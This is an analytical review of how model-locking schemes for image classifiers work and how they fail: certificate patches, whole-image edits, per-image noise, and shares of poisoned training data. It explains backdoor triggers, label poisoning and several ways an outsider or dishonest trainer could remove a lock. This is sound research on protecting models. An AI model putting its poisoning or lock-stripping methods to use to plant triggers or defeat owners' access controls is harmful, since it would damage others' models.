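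s_k(x + c) = s_k(x) + a_k, with a_k = w_k · c

The stamp adds a fixed amount a_k to the score of class k, whatever the picture shows. The corner where the stamp goes never varies in ordinary pictures, so training can set the a_k freely without changing how the classifier ranks the classes for those pictures.

A normally trained linear classifier can be locked to the fixed class "ship" by adding a constant L to the offset of "ship". If L is large enough to beat any other score, the classifier labels every ordinary picture a ship. The corner weights are then set so that the stamp subtracts L from the "ship" score and adds nothing to the other classes, which gives every stamped picture its original scores. Authorised accuracy equals the baseline and unauthorised accuracy equals chance, so the lock is flawless by the usual measures.

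It is also very weak. For an ordinary picture of a cat, every score except "ship" is exactly the normal classifier's, so the second-highest score gives the normal classifier's answer. This fails only for pictures that the normal classifier would call ships, and an outsider with a few labelled images can correct for that by estimating L and subtracting it. Someone with a copy of the model can remove the lock by changing a single number.

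The added class can be built in the same way and is even easier to undo. If a classifier for 37 breeds of cat and dog has 38 outputs, a thief can tell that one is extra and delete it without losing accuracy, because no picture belongs there. In Gao and colleagues' ModelLock experiments, the added class reduced unauthorised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 0% and 0.2%. On Pets, it left accuracy at 11% to 16% when the certificate was an oil-pastel effect applied to the whole image, and at 24% to 49% when it was a baseball added to the background. For the pictures still classified correctly, the right breed outscored the added class without any tampering. Gao and colleagues don't report how many more pictures had the right breed in second place, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of second-highest scores for any lock of this kind.

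The next-class rule cannot be met by an offset. Take a cat x that the lock handles as intended. Without the stamp "deer" has to beat "cat", and with the stamp "cat" has to beat "deer":

s_deer(x) > s_cat(x)

s_cat(x) + a_cat > s_deer(x) + a_deer

Adding the two inequalities leaves a_cat > a_deer. A deer gives a_deer > a_dog in the same way, and so on through the list until a truck gives a_truck > a_airplane. Written as differences and added up, the ten inequalities become

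(a_airplane − a_automobile) + (a_automobile − a_bird) + … + (a_truck − a_airplane) > 0

Every term on the left appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is 0 and the requirement becomes 0 > 0, which is impossible. Any linear classifier must therefore have at least one class in which no picture is classified correctly with the stamp and as the next class without it.

When there are only two classes, random wrong labels run into the same problem. The ideal "cat" score for an ordinary cat is below the "ship" score, and the stamp has to reverse this, so a_cat must exceed a_ship, but for an ordinary ship a_ship must exceed a_cat. If the random labels are drawn from all classes, the ideal scores are equal on every ordinary picture, so a stamp that adds a fixed amount to each class's score gives every stamped picture the same answer.

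Under these three rules, the effect of the stamp has to depend on the picture. A network with hidden layers can learn this, and M-LOCK's five-layer network learned the next-class rule on MNIST with 98.4% authorised accuracy and 0.1% unauthorised accuracy. The next-class rule forces the network to combine the stamp with the picture, but its wrong answers follow a simple code that an outsider could use. The owner can avoid this by choosing a fixed class, which reveals nothing in the answer, but the network may then learn little more than an offset.

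Whether trained networks take this shortcut is unknown. The linear case proves that it exists, and training often settles on simple solutions, but a deep network has many others available. In *IDEA*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2024) argue that M-LOCK and similar locks mainly change the decision boundaries in the last layers, while the features in the early layers stay almost identical with and without the certificate and so still leak what the model can do. An offset-like lock would produce this pattern, but it is not strong evidence of one, since early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which a few bright pixels in a corner would barely alter in any network. A sharper test would be to gradually lower the offset of the fixed class in a classifier locked with one, and measure how far accuracy on ordinary pictures recovers.

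## The certificate pattern: its form, size and position

The owner must also choose the certificate's appearance and position. A few bright pixels in a corner are easy to add and leave most of the image unchanged, and they worked well as a lock for CIFAR-10. A similar patch had almost no effect when Gao and colleagues added it to photographs of cats and dogs.

### Bright pixels in a dark corner

In the M-LOCK preprint, Ren and colleagues tried two certificates, which they call motifs. One is several separate bright pixels, and the other is a small pattern of bright pixels. Both go in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary digit images, so no digit can contain a certificate by accident.

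Photographs have no such corner. Part of a white van may look like the stamp, so an outsider gets a correct answer without adding it. A bright background may also hide a paying customer's stamp and cause a wrong answer.

Authorised accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the two motifs on five of the six image sets, under every label rule. On the sixth, traffic signs, switching from separate pixels to the pattern raised authorised accuracy from 86.3% to 91.3% under the fixed-class rule and from 87.0% to 91.3% under the next-class rule.

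### Random positions

Ren and colleagues also trained locks with the separate pixels at a random place in each picture. The table gives the percentage-point change in authorised accuracy compared with the fixed corner.

| Image set | Fixed class | Next class | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| GTSRB | +6.4 | +6.2 | +2.5 |
| MNIST | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
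| Fashion-MNIST | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| SVHN | −1.1 | −10.8 | −8.1 |

Authorised accuracy rose most on traffic signs with the fixed-class rule, from 86.3% to 92.7%, and fell most on SVHN with the next-class rule, from 95.5% to 84.8%. Many of the smaller changes are within the reported margins of error, but for each image set the direction is the same under all three label rules.

A plausible reason for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST is that the objects are light on a dark background, so a bright stamp always shows in the corner but can vanish on a white stroke. A random position also removes the guarantee against accidental certificates. This is clearest under the next-class rule, where a perfect lock would classify no ordinary picture correctly. With random positions, unauthorised accuracy under that rule rose from 0.1% to 2.2% on MNIST and from 0.7% to 3.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

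When the position of the certificate pattern varied, authorised accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 91.4%, above the baseline of 89.8%. The gains on CIFAR may be unrelated to the lock. Blanking out a random square in each training picture is a common way to improve a classifier, because the classifier then cannot rely on any single part of the object. A pattern that changes position might have the same effect on a small scale. Ren and colleagues did not test this explanation.

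### Stamps that the classifier misses

The traffic-sign results are harder to interpret because the preprint gives conflicting positions for the certificate. According to the text, each certificate was about the size of a Post-it note and at a random location on the image, but the caption of the example pictures puts it in the bottom right corner. The main results probably used the corner, since the same results appear in the fixed-position column of the table that compares positions.

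If so, why would a corner stamp cost traffic signs 12 points and CIFAR-10 almost nothing? One possibility is that the network misses the stamp on some signs and treats them as ordinary pictures. If it misses a share m of the stamps, then

authorised accuracy = (1 − m) · baseline + m · unauthorised accuracy

Solving for m gives similar answers under two different label rules.

| Certificate on traffic signs | m, fixed class | m, next class |
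|---|---|---|
| Separate pixels, corner | 13% | 12% |
| Pattern, corner | 7% | 7% |
| Separate pixels, random position | 6% | 5% |

One would expect this agreement if the errors come from missing the stamp, since detecting it does not depend on the false labels. The random-class rule fits less well. A classifier that misses 12% of the stamps should lose about 6 points under that rule, because it still gets half the ordinary signs right, but it lost only 2. The owner could settle this by looking at the wrong answers. Under the fixed-class rule, a missed stamp produces the fixed class, while a stamp that covers an important part of the sign should produce various wrong classes. Ren and colleagues don't report which wrong answers the classifier gave for the certified signs.

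Overlap between the stamp and the digit can't explain most of the accuracy lost to random placement on SVHN, even though the digit fills much of the picture. A stamp that covers part of a digit does so whatever the false labels are, but random placement lowered accuracy by 1 point under the fixed-class rule and by 11 under the next-class rule. A simple offset can't satisfy the next-class rule, so that rule may be harder to learn when the stamp moves. The margin of error for the next-class result is 4.7 points, far larger than for most of the others, which suggests that some runs went badly.

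### Cropping, flipping and pooling

Training programs often alter the pictures at random so that the network sees more variety, and this can damage a certificate. Mirroring does little harm, because it moves the stamp to the other bottom corner in half the pictures and the network learns to accept the stamp in either corner.

Cropping is more dangerous. A common training recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border to each 32×32 picture, then cuts out a random 32×32 window. If the owner has put a 3×3 stamp in the corner before this step, the window misses it completely in 40% of cases and includes all of it in only 31%. The pictures that lose their stamp keep their true labels, so they train the network to classify outsiders' pictures correctly.

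This probably did not happen in M-LOCK's CIFAR-10 experiments. With random labels, even a few such pictures would make the true class the most common label on unstamped images. Unauthorised accuracy would then be high, but it was 8.1%. Ren and colleagues must have stamped the pictures after any cropping, or not cropped them. Their preprint doesn't describe this step.

The network's design also affects how much position matters. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that detects the stamp in one corner detects it anywhere. Later layers usually pool the results by taking the average or maximum over a region, which discards the exact position. Such a network may accept a stamp in the wrong place even if the owner always put it in the corner. M-LOCK's MNIST network was fully connected, with separate weights for every pixel, so it had to learn each position separately,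 but it still lost at most 0.3 points.

In ordinary backdoors, the pattern's position can matter little. *Follow My Eyes* (2026) describes a backdoor in a network that predicts where people will look in a picture. Moving the visible patch to the bottom right, making it smaller, or changing its colour or shape left the attack's success rate between 57% and 64%.

Some networks do not pass a signal from the corner of the picture to where it is needed. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, had this problem with networks that find objects in a scene, which may detect a small object from a small part of the picture that might not include the corner. They solved it with a block that averages each filter's output over the entire picture and feeds the result back to every position.

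### How large a patch has to be

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports how the size of the trigger affects a backdoor in a network that learns to drive by imitating recorded driving. The experimenters put a red square in the top left of 5% of the frames labelled with the accelerator and varied its width from 1 to 96 pixels, training five networks for each size. The backdoor became almost perfectly reliable when the square was 5 to 10 pixels wide, and larger squares did not improve it.

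Sutton and colleagues found that a patch can also be too big. They edit a finished network instead of poisoning its training data. They change a few weights so that one filter responds only to a special patch, and replace the constants in the last layer with random ones that ruin the answers. When the filter detects the patch, its signal restores the original constants. The patch has to fill the filter's input area, which is small in early layers and large in late ones. In an early layer, the filter has too few features to work reliably. In a late layer, the patch is so large that it covers part of the picture and lowers authorised accuracy.

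### Editing the whole picture

Gao and colleagues' ModelLock avoids the problem of position by changing the entire image. The owner's secret is a short text, such as "with oil pastel", together with the image-editing program that carries it out. The program is a diffusion model, a network that produces pictures by removing noise in steps. Gao and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix, which edits a photograph according to a written instruction. Five steps, fewer than usual, were enough and kept the edits slight.

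The owner then mixes the edit G with the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − γ) · x + γ · G(x, prompt)

At γ = 0 the picture is unchanged, and at γ = 1 only the edited version remains. The owner edits 95% of the training pictures this way and keeps their true labels. The owner leaves the other 5% unedited and labels them with the added class. To use the locked classifier, a customer needs the prompt, the same diffusion model and the same settings.

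To find prompts, Gao and colleagues showed some of the training pictures to OpenAI's GPT-4V and asked it for painting styles and for objects unrelated to the pictures. They compared 20 styles and 50 objects on Pets. Styles locked the classifier better than objects did, and painting styles and the styles of particular artists worked best. Adding a related object, such as a koala behind a dog, locked the classifier more firmly than adding an unrelated one, but it lowered authorised accuracy because the edit sometimes altered the dog.

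Edits that change the picture more tend to lock the classifier better. In tests with Pets, unauthorised accuracy fell sharply as γ increased, while authorised accuracy fell much less. When the prompt was a string of meaningless characters, the edit was almost invisible and the lock was poor, with unauthorised accuracy between 25% and 59%.

A different scheme has the same trade-off. *Preventing AI misuse state of the art research and its flaws*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises experiments in which the owner scrambles every training picture block by block with a secret key and leaves all the labels correct. With blocks of size 2, authorised accuracy was 94.7% and accuracy on unscrambled pictures was 34.4%; with size 8, they were 87.0% and 15.7%. The classifier fails on unscrambled pictures here because they differ so much from its training pictures, so the scrambling has to be severe.

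FMLock, an anonymous proposal from 2023, also changes the whole image, but always in the same way. Gao and colleagues describe its certificate as a single image of Gaussian noise, random values drawn from a bell curve, which the owner adds to every training sample. They argue that their own edits are harder to attack because they differ from image to image. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, lists FMLock as a model that behaves differently with and without a key. Neither source reports FMLock's accuracy, so they don't show how well the noise works.

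### Why patches failed on Pets

Gao and colleagues also tried patterns from earlier backdoor research as certificates. They used the same method as for ModelLock, stamping 95% of the pictures. Each pair in the table gives authorised and then unauthorised accuracy on Pets, in per cent.

| Certificate | Transformer (MAE) | ResNet-50 (SimCLR) |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | 93.0 | 87.2 |
| Patch, size 5 | 92.6 / 92.6 | 85.2 / 85.2 |
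| Patch, size 20 | 92.6 / 92.7 | 85.1 / 84.7 |
| Patch, size 50 | 92.7 / 90.5 | 85.5 / 83.1 |
| Slight warping of the whole picture | 91.8 / 87.6 | 84.7 / 60.9 |
| Colour filter | 92.8 / 21.4 | 86.6 / 13.0 |
| ModelLock, oil pastel | 92.1 / 15.1 | 85.5 / 11.3 |
| Blended picture of Hello Kitty | 91.4 / 5.4 | 86.5 / 7.0 |

MAE and SimCLR are methods of pretraining, or training a network on a large collection of images before adapting it to a particular task. MAE trains the network to fill in hidden parts of an image. SimCLR trains it to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image.

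The patches barely locked either network, whatever the patch size. The best lock was the crudest whole-image pattern, a Hello Kitty picture mixed into every photograph at one fifth of full strength, which beat ModelLock on both networks. Gao and colleagues still prefer ModelLock because an attacker who sees a few certified images will notice the cartoon at once.

Small patches had worked well in M-LOCK and Authority Backdoor. The patch's size relative to the image is unlikely to be the reason. Yang and colleagues used a 3×3 patch, which covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. If the Pets images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for that transformer, a patch 20 pixels wide covers 0.8% and one 50 pixels wide covers 5%.

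Transformers can also learn to respond to patches. Yang and colleagues locked one on CIFAR-10 with 85.2% authorised and 6.5% unauthorised accuracy. Its baseline was 85.3%, far below the 98.8% of the pretrained transformer in the ModelLock experiments, so they probably trained it from scratch. Pretraining may therefore make a patch lock harder to learn. A pretrained network already recognises animals well, and SimCLR in particular teaches it to ignore details that appear in some crops of a photograph but not in others. But Sutton and colleagues put patch locks into pretrained networks, including a ResNet-50 and a transformer, by editing their weights. Pretrained networks can therefore hold such a lock, though ordinary training may fail to produce it.

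Because so few pictures are relabelled, the network can reach a low training loss without learning to detect the certificate. Pets has about 3,700 training photographs, so 5% is fewer than 200, or about five per breed. If the network ignores the certificate and gives every picture's true class a probability of 0.95 and the added class 0.05, its average cross-entropy is 0.20, compared with 0.62 for a similar network under M-LOCK's recipe on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy is also the same with and without the stamp, as happened with the smallest patch. In the ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues also found that the lock held only until the stamped share reached about 92%.

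Yet the colour filter and the blended picture worked with the same 5%. Cropping could explain the difference, because a crop may cut off a patch but can't remove a pattern that covers the whole picture. Let s be the stamped share and ℓ the fraction of stamped pictures that lose their patch. Among training pictures with no visible stamp, true labels outnumber false ones when

s · ℓ > 1 − s, or ℓ > (1 − s) / s

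When 95% of the pictures are stamped, this happens as soon as 5.3% of those lose the patch, but when half are stamped it can never happen, because ℓ would have to exceed 1. Random cropping is routine when adapting pretrained networks, and it could easily remove a small corner patch from more than 5.3% of pictures. This explanation is a guess, because the description of the ModelLock experiments doesn't mention cropping. It also doesn't explain why warping failed, since warping affects the whole image. Perhaps the distortion was too slight for the network to learn from so few relabelled examples.

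A small experiment on Pets could separate these causes. The owner would train four locks with the patch of size 20, using a stamped share of either 95% or 50% and adding the patch either before or after cropping. If the lock at 95% works only when the patch is added after cropping, then cropping caused the failure. If only the lower share helps, the network had too few relabelled pictures to learn from. If all four locks fail, pretraining becomes the most likely cause, and the next step would be to repeat the test on an untrained network.

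Whole-image patterns are not always easier to learn. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* reports that in the driving experiments, a Gaussian-noise trigger was less reliable than the red square when 5% of the frames carried it, so contrast may matter as much as area.

### A different certificate for every picture

A fixed pattern is easy to spot given a few certified images. In ActiveDaemon, Ren and colleagues replaced it with faint noise that a separate encoder network computes for each image.

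The encoder takes the picture and a string of text, such as a user's name. The string becomes 127 bits, of which 64 hold the message and 63 serve to correct errors. A network layer turns the bits into a small colour image and enlarges it to the size of the picture. The encoder processes both together and outputs the noise E(x, t), where x is the picture and t the text. The certified picture is

x′ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · E(x, t)

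where λ sets the strength of the noise. A second network, the decoder, tries to read the bits back from x′, and a third, the critic, tries to tell certified pictures from ordinary ones. The training program lowers a weighted sum of four terms:

error = −2 · SSIM + 1.5 · LPIPS + 1.5 · message error + 0.5 · critic's term

SSIM is higher for pictures with similar brightness, contrast and structure, so it has a minus sign. LPIPS compares the features that an image network extracts from the two pictures and is lower when they look alike. These two terms and the critic make the noise harder to see, while the message error keeps it strong enough for the message to be read. The owner then uses the encoder to stamp part of the training set and trains the classifier as in M-LOCK.

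Ren and colleagues compared how visible the two certificates are. They also report PSNR, which measures the average change per pixel and is higher for fainter changes.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, M-LOCK | CIFAR-10, ActiveDaemon | ImageNet, M-LOCK | ImageNet, ActiveDaemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 25.0 | 32.1 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.975 | 0.894 |
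| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.0174 | 0.0027 | 0.0795 | 0.0368 |

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the PSNR values correspond to a typical change of about 14 levels for M-LOCK and 6 for ActiveDaemon on CIFAR-10, and about 16 and 11 on ImageNet. M-LOCK's better SSIM on ImageNet makes sense because its patch leaves most of the picture untouched and SSIM averages over many small regions. However, these scores treat a patch very differently from faint noise across the whole image. Regardless of the average score, a person may notice a white square immediately and overlook the noise.

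The noise works only on the picture it was made for. Ren and colleagues added to each test picture a certificate that the encoder had computed for a different one. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.5%, barely above the 11.3% for pictures with no certificate. It was 1.9% on CIFAR-100 and 0.3% on ImageNet. Someone who intercepts a certified picture therefore can't reuse its noise on other pictures, as they could with M-LOCK's patch.

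The paper doesn't explain how the classifier detects the mismatch. The noise may follow the outlines and textures of its own picture, so that on another picture it looks like a faint image of a different object. By the paper's formulas, a valid certificate makes up a fraction λ of the final picture, while the mismatched one was added at full strength. If the program did this, the stronger noise may have caused some of the failure, though the formulas may just use loose notation.

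The encoder and classifier need not match as closely. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 pictures, the ImageNet classifier still had an authorised accuracy of 74.3%, compared with 75.5% for an encoder trained on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues present this as a convenience, because customers can use one encoder for many kinds of picture. But if the classifier was never trained on the other encoder's noise, as their wording suggests, it responds to a general type of noise rather than to one encoder's secret.

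### Damaged certificates

Compression, resizing or a poor connection can break the certificate in a customer's picture before it reaches the classifier, even if the certificate looks fine to the customer. Most locks then give a wrong answer without warning. The added class is better in this respect because a customer who gets it knows that the certificate failed.

Ren and colleagues tested ActiveDaemon with part of the noise missing. They kept the certificate at randomly chosen pixels and restored the original image at the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply when no more than 60% of the pixels carried the certificate, to about 24% on CIFAR-10, 5% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on ImageNet. They consider this protection against someone who has obtained part of a certificate, but it also means that customers need most of the noise to arrive intact.

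JPEG compression is a particular risk because it discards fine detail that people barely see, which is also where an invisible certificate is likely to be. Ren and colleagues prepared the decoder for this by passing certified pictures through simulated compression and two kinds of noise during training, and the extra bits let it correct up to ten errors. But the decoder only reads the user's text. The classifier has to recognise the certificate without the decoder, and the paper reports no test of the classifier's accuracy on compressed pictures.

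They suggest adding noise to some of the ordinary training pictures while keeping their false labels. This teaches the classifier not to mistake random noise for a certificate, but it doesn't teach it to accept a damaged certificate. For that, the owner would also have to train it on damaged certified pictures with their true labels.

Yang and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to all their training pictures to make the certificate harder to reconstruct, and authorised accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.1% to 78.5%. Much of that loss probably comes from noise on the objects themselves, so milder damage to the pictures should reduce accuracy less. A bright patch ought to survive compression better than faint noise, and an oil-pastel effect might too, but a fair comparison would need all three certificates tested on the same pictures at the same compression settings.

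## How much of the training data must be altered

The share of training pictures that carry the certificate varies widely between locks, from perhaps a fifth in ActiveDaemon to half in M-LOCK and 95% in ModelLock. In each case, the owner divides a fixed set of pictures between teaching the classifier its task and teaching it to fail without the certificate.

### What counts as poisoned

In research on backdoor attacks, the poisoning rate is the fraction of training examples the attacker alters. In the ActiveDaemon paper, Ren and colleagues use the term for the stamped pictures only. They describe protecting a model "by poisoning a small proportion (23%) of training samples", but the owner also gives false labels to the other 77%. In the basic recipe, the owner therefore changes either the picture or the label of every example, except for unstamped pictures whose assigned label happens to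 be correct. Under the fixed-class rule, with 23% of the pictures stamped, these exceptions make up about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

A low poisoning rate in this sense means more false labels, so the stamped share is a clearer figure.

| Lock | Stamped, with true labels | Unstamped, with false labels |
|---|---|---|
| M-LOCK | 50% | 50% |
| ActiveDaemon | 20%, 23% or 50% | 80%, 77% or 50% |
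| ModelLock | 95% | 5% |

ActiveDaemon has three entries because Ren and colleagues give three figures for the share of stamped pictures in what seem to be the same experiments. They set the share to 0.2 when they define it, report 23% with the main results, and later write that they first chose 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the main experiment reached an authorised accuracy of 92.4%, but when they varied the share, 0.2 gave only 88.9%. Raising the share to 23% would add 1,500 stamped pictures, which is unlikely to account for the 3.5-point difference. The main CIFAR-10 result may therefore come from a network trained with a larger share, possibly the original 0.5.

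### From 1% to 99%

Ren and colleagues trained ActiveDaemon locks on CIFAR-10 and on their 400-class subset of ImageNet, stamping from 1% to 99% of the training images. They plot the results and report these percentages in the text.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 400 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 93.4 | 76.7 |
| Authorised accuracy, lowest share | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Authorised accuracy, share of about a fifth | 88.9 (at 0.2) | over 78.9 (at 0.23) |
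| Authorised accuracy, highest reached | 92.8 | 79.8 |
| Unauthorised accuracy, shares up to 0.92 | about 10 | about 0.1 |

Above a share of 0.92, outsiders start to get correct answers on both image sets. Ren and colleagues recommend a share between 0.23 and 0.9.

The shape of the ImageNet curve is more reliable than its exact accuracy values. Authorised accuracy is above the baseline from a share of 0.23 onwards, even though a lock gives the network fewer true labels to learn from. It is also above the 75.4% in the main results. The unauthorised accuracy of 0.1% matches chance for 1,000 classes, not for 400. Perhaps these networks had different training settings or a different selection of classes.

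### Too few stamped pictures

At a share of 0.2, the owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier stamps 10,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 1,000 per class. Authorised users depend on what the network learns from these stamped pictures. Under the fixed-class rule, the owner relabels the other 40,000 pictures as "ship", so the network learns nothing from them about how a cat differs from a dog.

False labels are more useful under the next-class rule, because unstamped pictures of the same class still share a label and the network can learn from this which pictures belong together. The rule should therefore need fewer stamped pictures, but there is little evidence that it does. In the ActiveDaemon comparison, the next-class rule beat the fixed class by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 but not at all on CIFAR-100, which has fewer pictures per class and should benefit more. Nobody has published tests of the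 next-class rule with different shares of stamped pictures.

At a share of 0.01, authorised accuracy was only 11.7%. The network probably treated certified pictures like ordinary ones and gave them the false answer. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the low accuracy, because the network had 500 correctly labelled pictures, enough to do noticeably better than guessing.

The loss of a network that recognises every picture but ignores the certificate supports this. With half the CIFAR-10 pictures stamped, it was 0.62 under the fixed-class rule. At any other stamped share s, such a network does best by giving a cat a probability of s for "cat" and 1 − s for "ship", and its average loss is

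0.9 · [−s · ln s − (1 − s) · ln(1 − s)]

This is also the most that training can still gain by making the network use the certificate.

| Stamped share | Stamped pictures | Relabelled pictures | Loss if the network ignores the certificate | Its answer for any cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 500 | 49,500 | 0.05 | ship |
| 0.2 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.45 | ship |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0.62 | a tie |
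| 0.92 | 46,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 | cat |
| 0.99 | 49,500 | 500 | 0.05 | cat |

Using the certificate barely reduces the training loss when either stamped or relabelled pictures are rare. If too few are stamped, customers get the same wrong answers as everyone else, and if too few are relabelled, outsiders get correct answers too.

ActiveDaemon's results are asymmetrical, even though the calculation is symmetrical. A network needs examples of all ten classes in many poses and settings to classify certified pictures. To lock out everyone else under the fixed-class rule, it only has to learn to label any picture without the certificate as a ship, and 4,000 examples were still enough for that.

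### Too few false labels

With few relabelled pictures, the network learns to recognise cats from certified pictures and applies this to ordinary ones, which look almost the same. Gao and colleagues varied the share of stamped pictures on Pets, using the oil-pastel edit and a pretrained transformer. Unauthorised accuracy rose with the share, most steeply around 95%. They attribute this to the small number of relabelled pictures left, and describe choosing the share as a trade-off between authorised accuracy and the strength of the lock.

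They still use 95% as their standard setting, although the curve for Pets is steep there. This did little harm on the other image sets in their main experiments, and the data below suggest why. The picture counts are 5% of each set's standard training data, and the accuracies are for the same transformer. Cars contains photographs of car models, Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and STL-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles.

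| Image set | Relabelled pictures | Unauthorised accuracy, oil pastel | Unauthorised accuracy, baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | about 180 | 15.1% | 38.0% |
| STL-10 | 250 | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Cars | about 410 | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Food-101 | about 3,800 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Pets has the fewest relabelled pictures and the weakest lock, and its lock was also the weakest on the three other networks that Gao and colleagues tried. This suggests that a few hundred false labels may be enough for an edit that covers the whole picture, and that an owner with a small image set should relabel a larger fraction of it. But the sets also differ in other ways. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds, so they may have been unusually good at recognising pets before the owner trained them.

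ActiveDaemon's sweep suggests that the share of stamped pictures matters, not only the number of relabelled ones. Both locks began to fail at a share of 0.92, where the owner relabels 4,000 pictures on CIFAR-10 and 38,400 on the ImageNet selection. If only the number of relabelled pictures mattered, the larger set should have tolerated a higher share. An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding stamped pictures while keeping the number of relabelled ones constant.

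The upper limit of 0.9 may also be too high for label rules other than the fixed class, which Ren and colleagues used in their main experiments and probably in the sweep. With random labels, the model still gave unauthorised users many correct answers on traffic signs, even at a share of one half. At 0.9 on CIFAR-10, 91% of the cat images are labelled "cat". Owners who choose random labels should therefore measure unauthorised accuracy before relying on a high share.

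### Why a backdoor needs so few

Chen and colleagues' face-recognition backdoor, triggered by a pair of glasses, needed 57 poisoned images among about 600,000, or roughly 0.01%. Some attacks without a trigger also alter very little of the data. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) corrupted fewer than 0.5% of the training labels, or fewer than 48 of about 9,600, and caused a network that identifies vehicles by sound to fail on one class. The attack changes the label "truck" to "car" on some recordings and leaves the other four classes unchanged.

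A lock has to change the answers for every class, and its altered examples, unlike a backdoor's, conflict with the unaltered ones. In the face-recognition experiment, no other training image showed those glasses with a different name, so the network could fit all 57 altered images without making more errors elsewhere. A lock that puts false labels on ordinary cat images conflicts with every ordinary cat image that still has its true label.

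An intruder who wanted to lock a classifier by changing labels in someone else's data would therefore need to change most of them. Under the fixed-class rule, "ship" becomes the most common label for unstamped cats only when more than half of them have it. If the wrong labels are random, the intruder has to change even more, because the true class remains the most common label until its share falls below 1/K. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that means relabelling more than 90% of the ordinary pictures, or 45,000 out of 50,000. Real networks don't follow label frequencies exactly, so these figures are rough estimates.

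The owner avoids this conflict by leaving no unedited picture with its true label, except by accident. That is why false labels on 5% of the pictures are enough for Gao and colleagues. They still have to edit the other 95%, because any unedited picture with its true label would teach the network to work for people without the certificate.

### Using each picture twice

Instead of splitting the pictures, the owner can put each one into the training set twice, once with the certificate and its true label and once without the certificate and with a false label. For CIFAR-10 this gives 50,000 stamped pictures and 50,000 relabelled ones. The stamped share is 50%, but the network learns from all the true labels. It also gets pairs of pictures that differ only in the certificate, which should make it easier to learn what the certificate does, but each pass through the data takes twice as long.

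A program can get much the same effect by drawing a new random split before every pass. If 20% of the pictures are stamped in each pass, each picture would carry the certificate in about 24 of ActiveDaemon's 120 passes, and the network would eventually train on every true label.

Some locks may reduce authorised users' accuracy so little because the programs redraw the split between stamped and unstamped pictures during training. Under a fixed split, M-LOCK's network learns CIFAR-100 from 250 correctly labelled pictures per class instead of 500, yet its authorised accuracy was less than one point below the baseline. In ActiveDaemon's ImageNet sweep, going from 276 stamped pictures per class to more than 1,100 added only about one point. That much extra data usually helps more. In the M-LOCK preprint, Ren and colleagues describe dividing the data into two equal parts, but they also write that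 they add the certificate "with a probability of 0.5", which could mean a new draw each time. The ActiveDaemon procedure makes the split once, before training starts. If the programs did redraw it, an owner who follows the written procedure and stamps 20% of the pictures would lose much more accuracy than the published results show.

Another substitute for changing the share is to change how much each false label counts. With a weight of λ on the relabelled pictures, the stamped pictures' share of the total weight is

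s / (s + λ · (1 − s))

A λ of 19 gives both groups equal weight when the stamped share is 0.95, and a λ of 0.25 does so when the share is 0.2. But weighting adds no new pictures, so the network may still memorise the roughly 180 relabelled photographs in Pets without learning a rule that holds for other ordinary photographs. Weighting also doesn't restore the true labels that the owner has overwritten.

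Yang and colleagues, who weight the loss in this way, don't give λ or the sizes of the two groups. They say only that both groups are samples from the original training set, so the groups could be separate parts of it or the same pictures used twice. Their results don't show which is true. A ResNet-18 lost 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, which would be surprisingly little if many pictures had lost their true labels, but it lost 6.5 points on CIFAR-100, which would be easier to explain if they had. Without λ and the stamped share, we can't compare their lock with the others on the same scale.

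### Does a low rate hide the lock?

Ren and colleagues prefer to stamp only a small share of the training data because they think this is stealthier and will keep attackers from detecting and cracking the lock. Stealth makes sense for a backdoor attacker, who slips altered examples into someone else's data set, where the victim may inspect them. But the owner of a lock usually prepares the data and trains the network in private, so an outsider never sees the training set, and someone with a stolen copy has only the weights. Both will notice the lock anyway once they try a few ordinary pictures.

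If someone did look through the training data, a small stamped share would make the tampering more obvious. When 23% of the CIFAR-10 pictures are stamped under the fixed-class rule, 69% have a wrong label. An inspector would notice thousands of cats and trucks labelled "ship" long before finding ActiveDaemon's faint noise.

Ren and colleagues' other reason is that stamping takes computing time. By their count, the encoder needs 10.3 billion operations to stamp a 400×400-pixel picture, and a ResNet-18 needs 1.8 billion to classify one. Training on a picture takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, so 120 passes take roughly 650 billion per picture. Stamping each picture once would add less than 2%, and raising the stamped share from 23% to 90% would add about 1%. That is little extra computing for a gain of four points in authorised accuracy, the difference between the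 two ends of the useful range on CIFAR-10.

Concealment matters when an outside provider trains the model, which is the case Gao and colleagues have in mind, because the provider sees every picture and label. In ModelLock's data, one class contains unedited photographs of every breed, which is easy to spot. A dishonest provider could delete that class before training, and the network would then not learn to fail on ordinary pictures. Since the edits are slight, much of the network's accuracy on edited pictures would probably carry over to ordinary ones, though Gao and colleagues don't test this.

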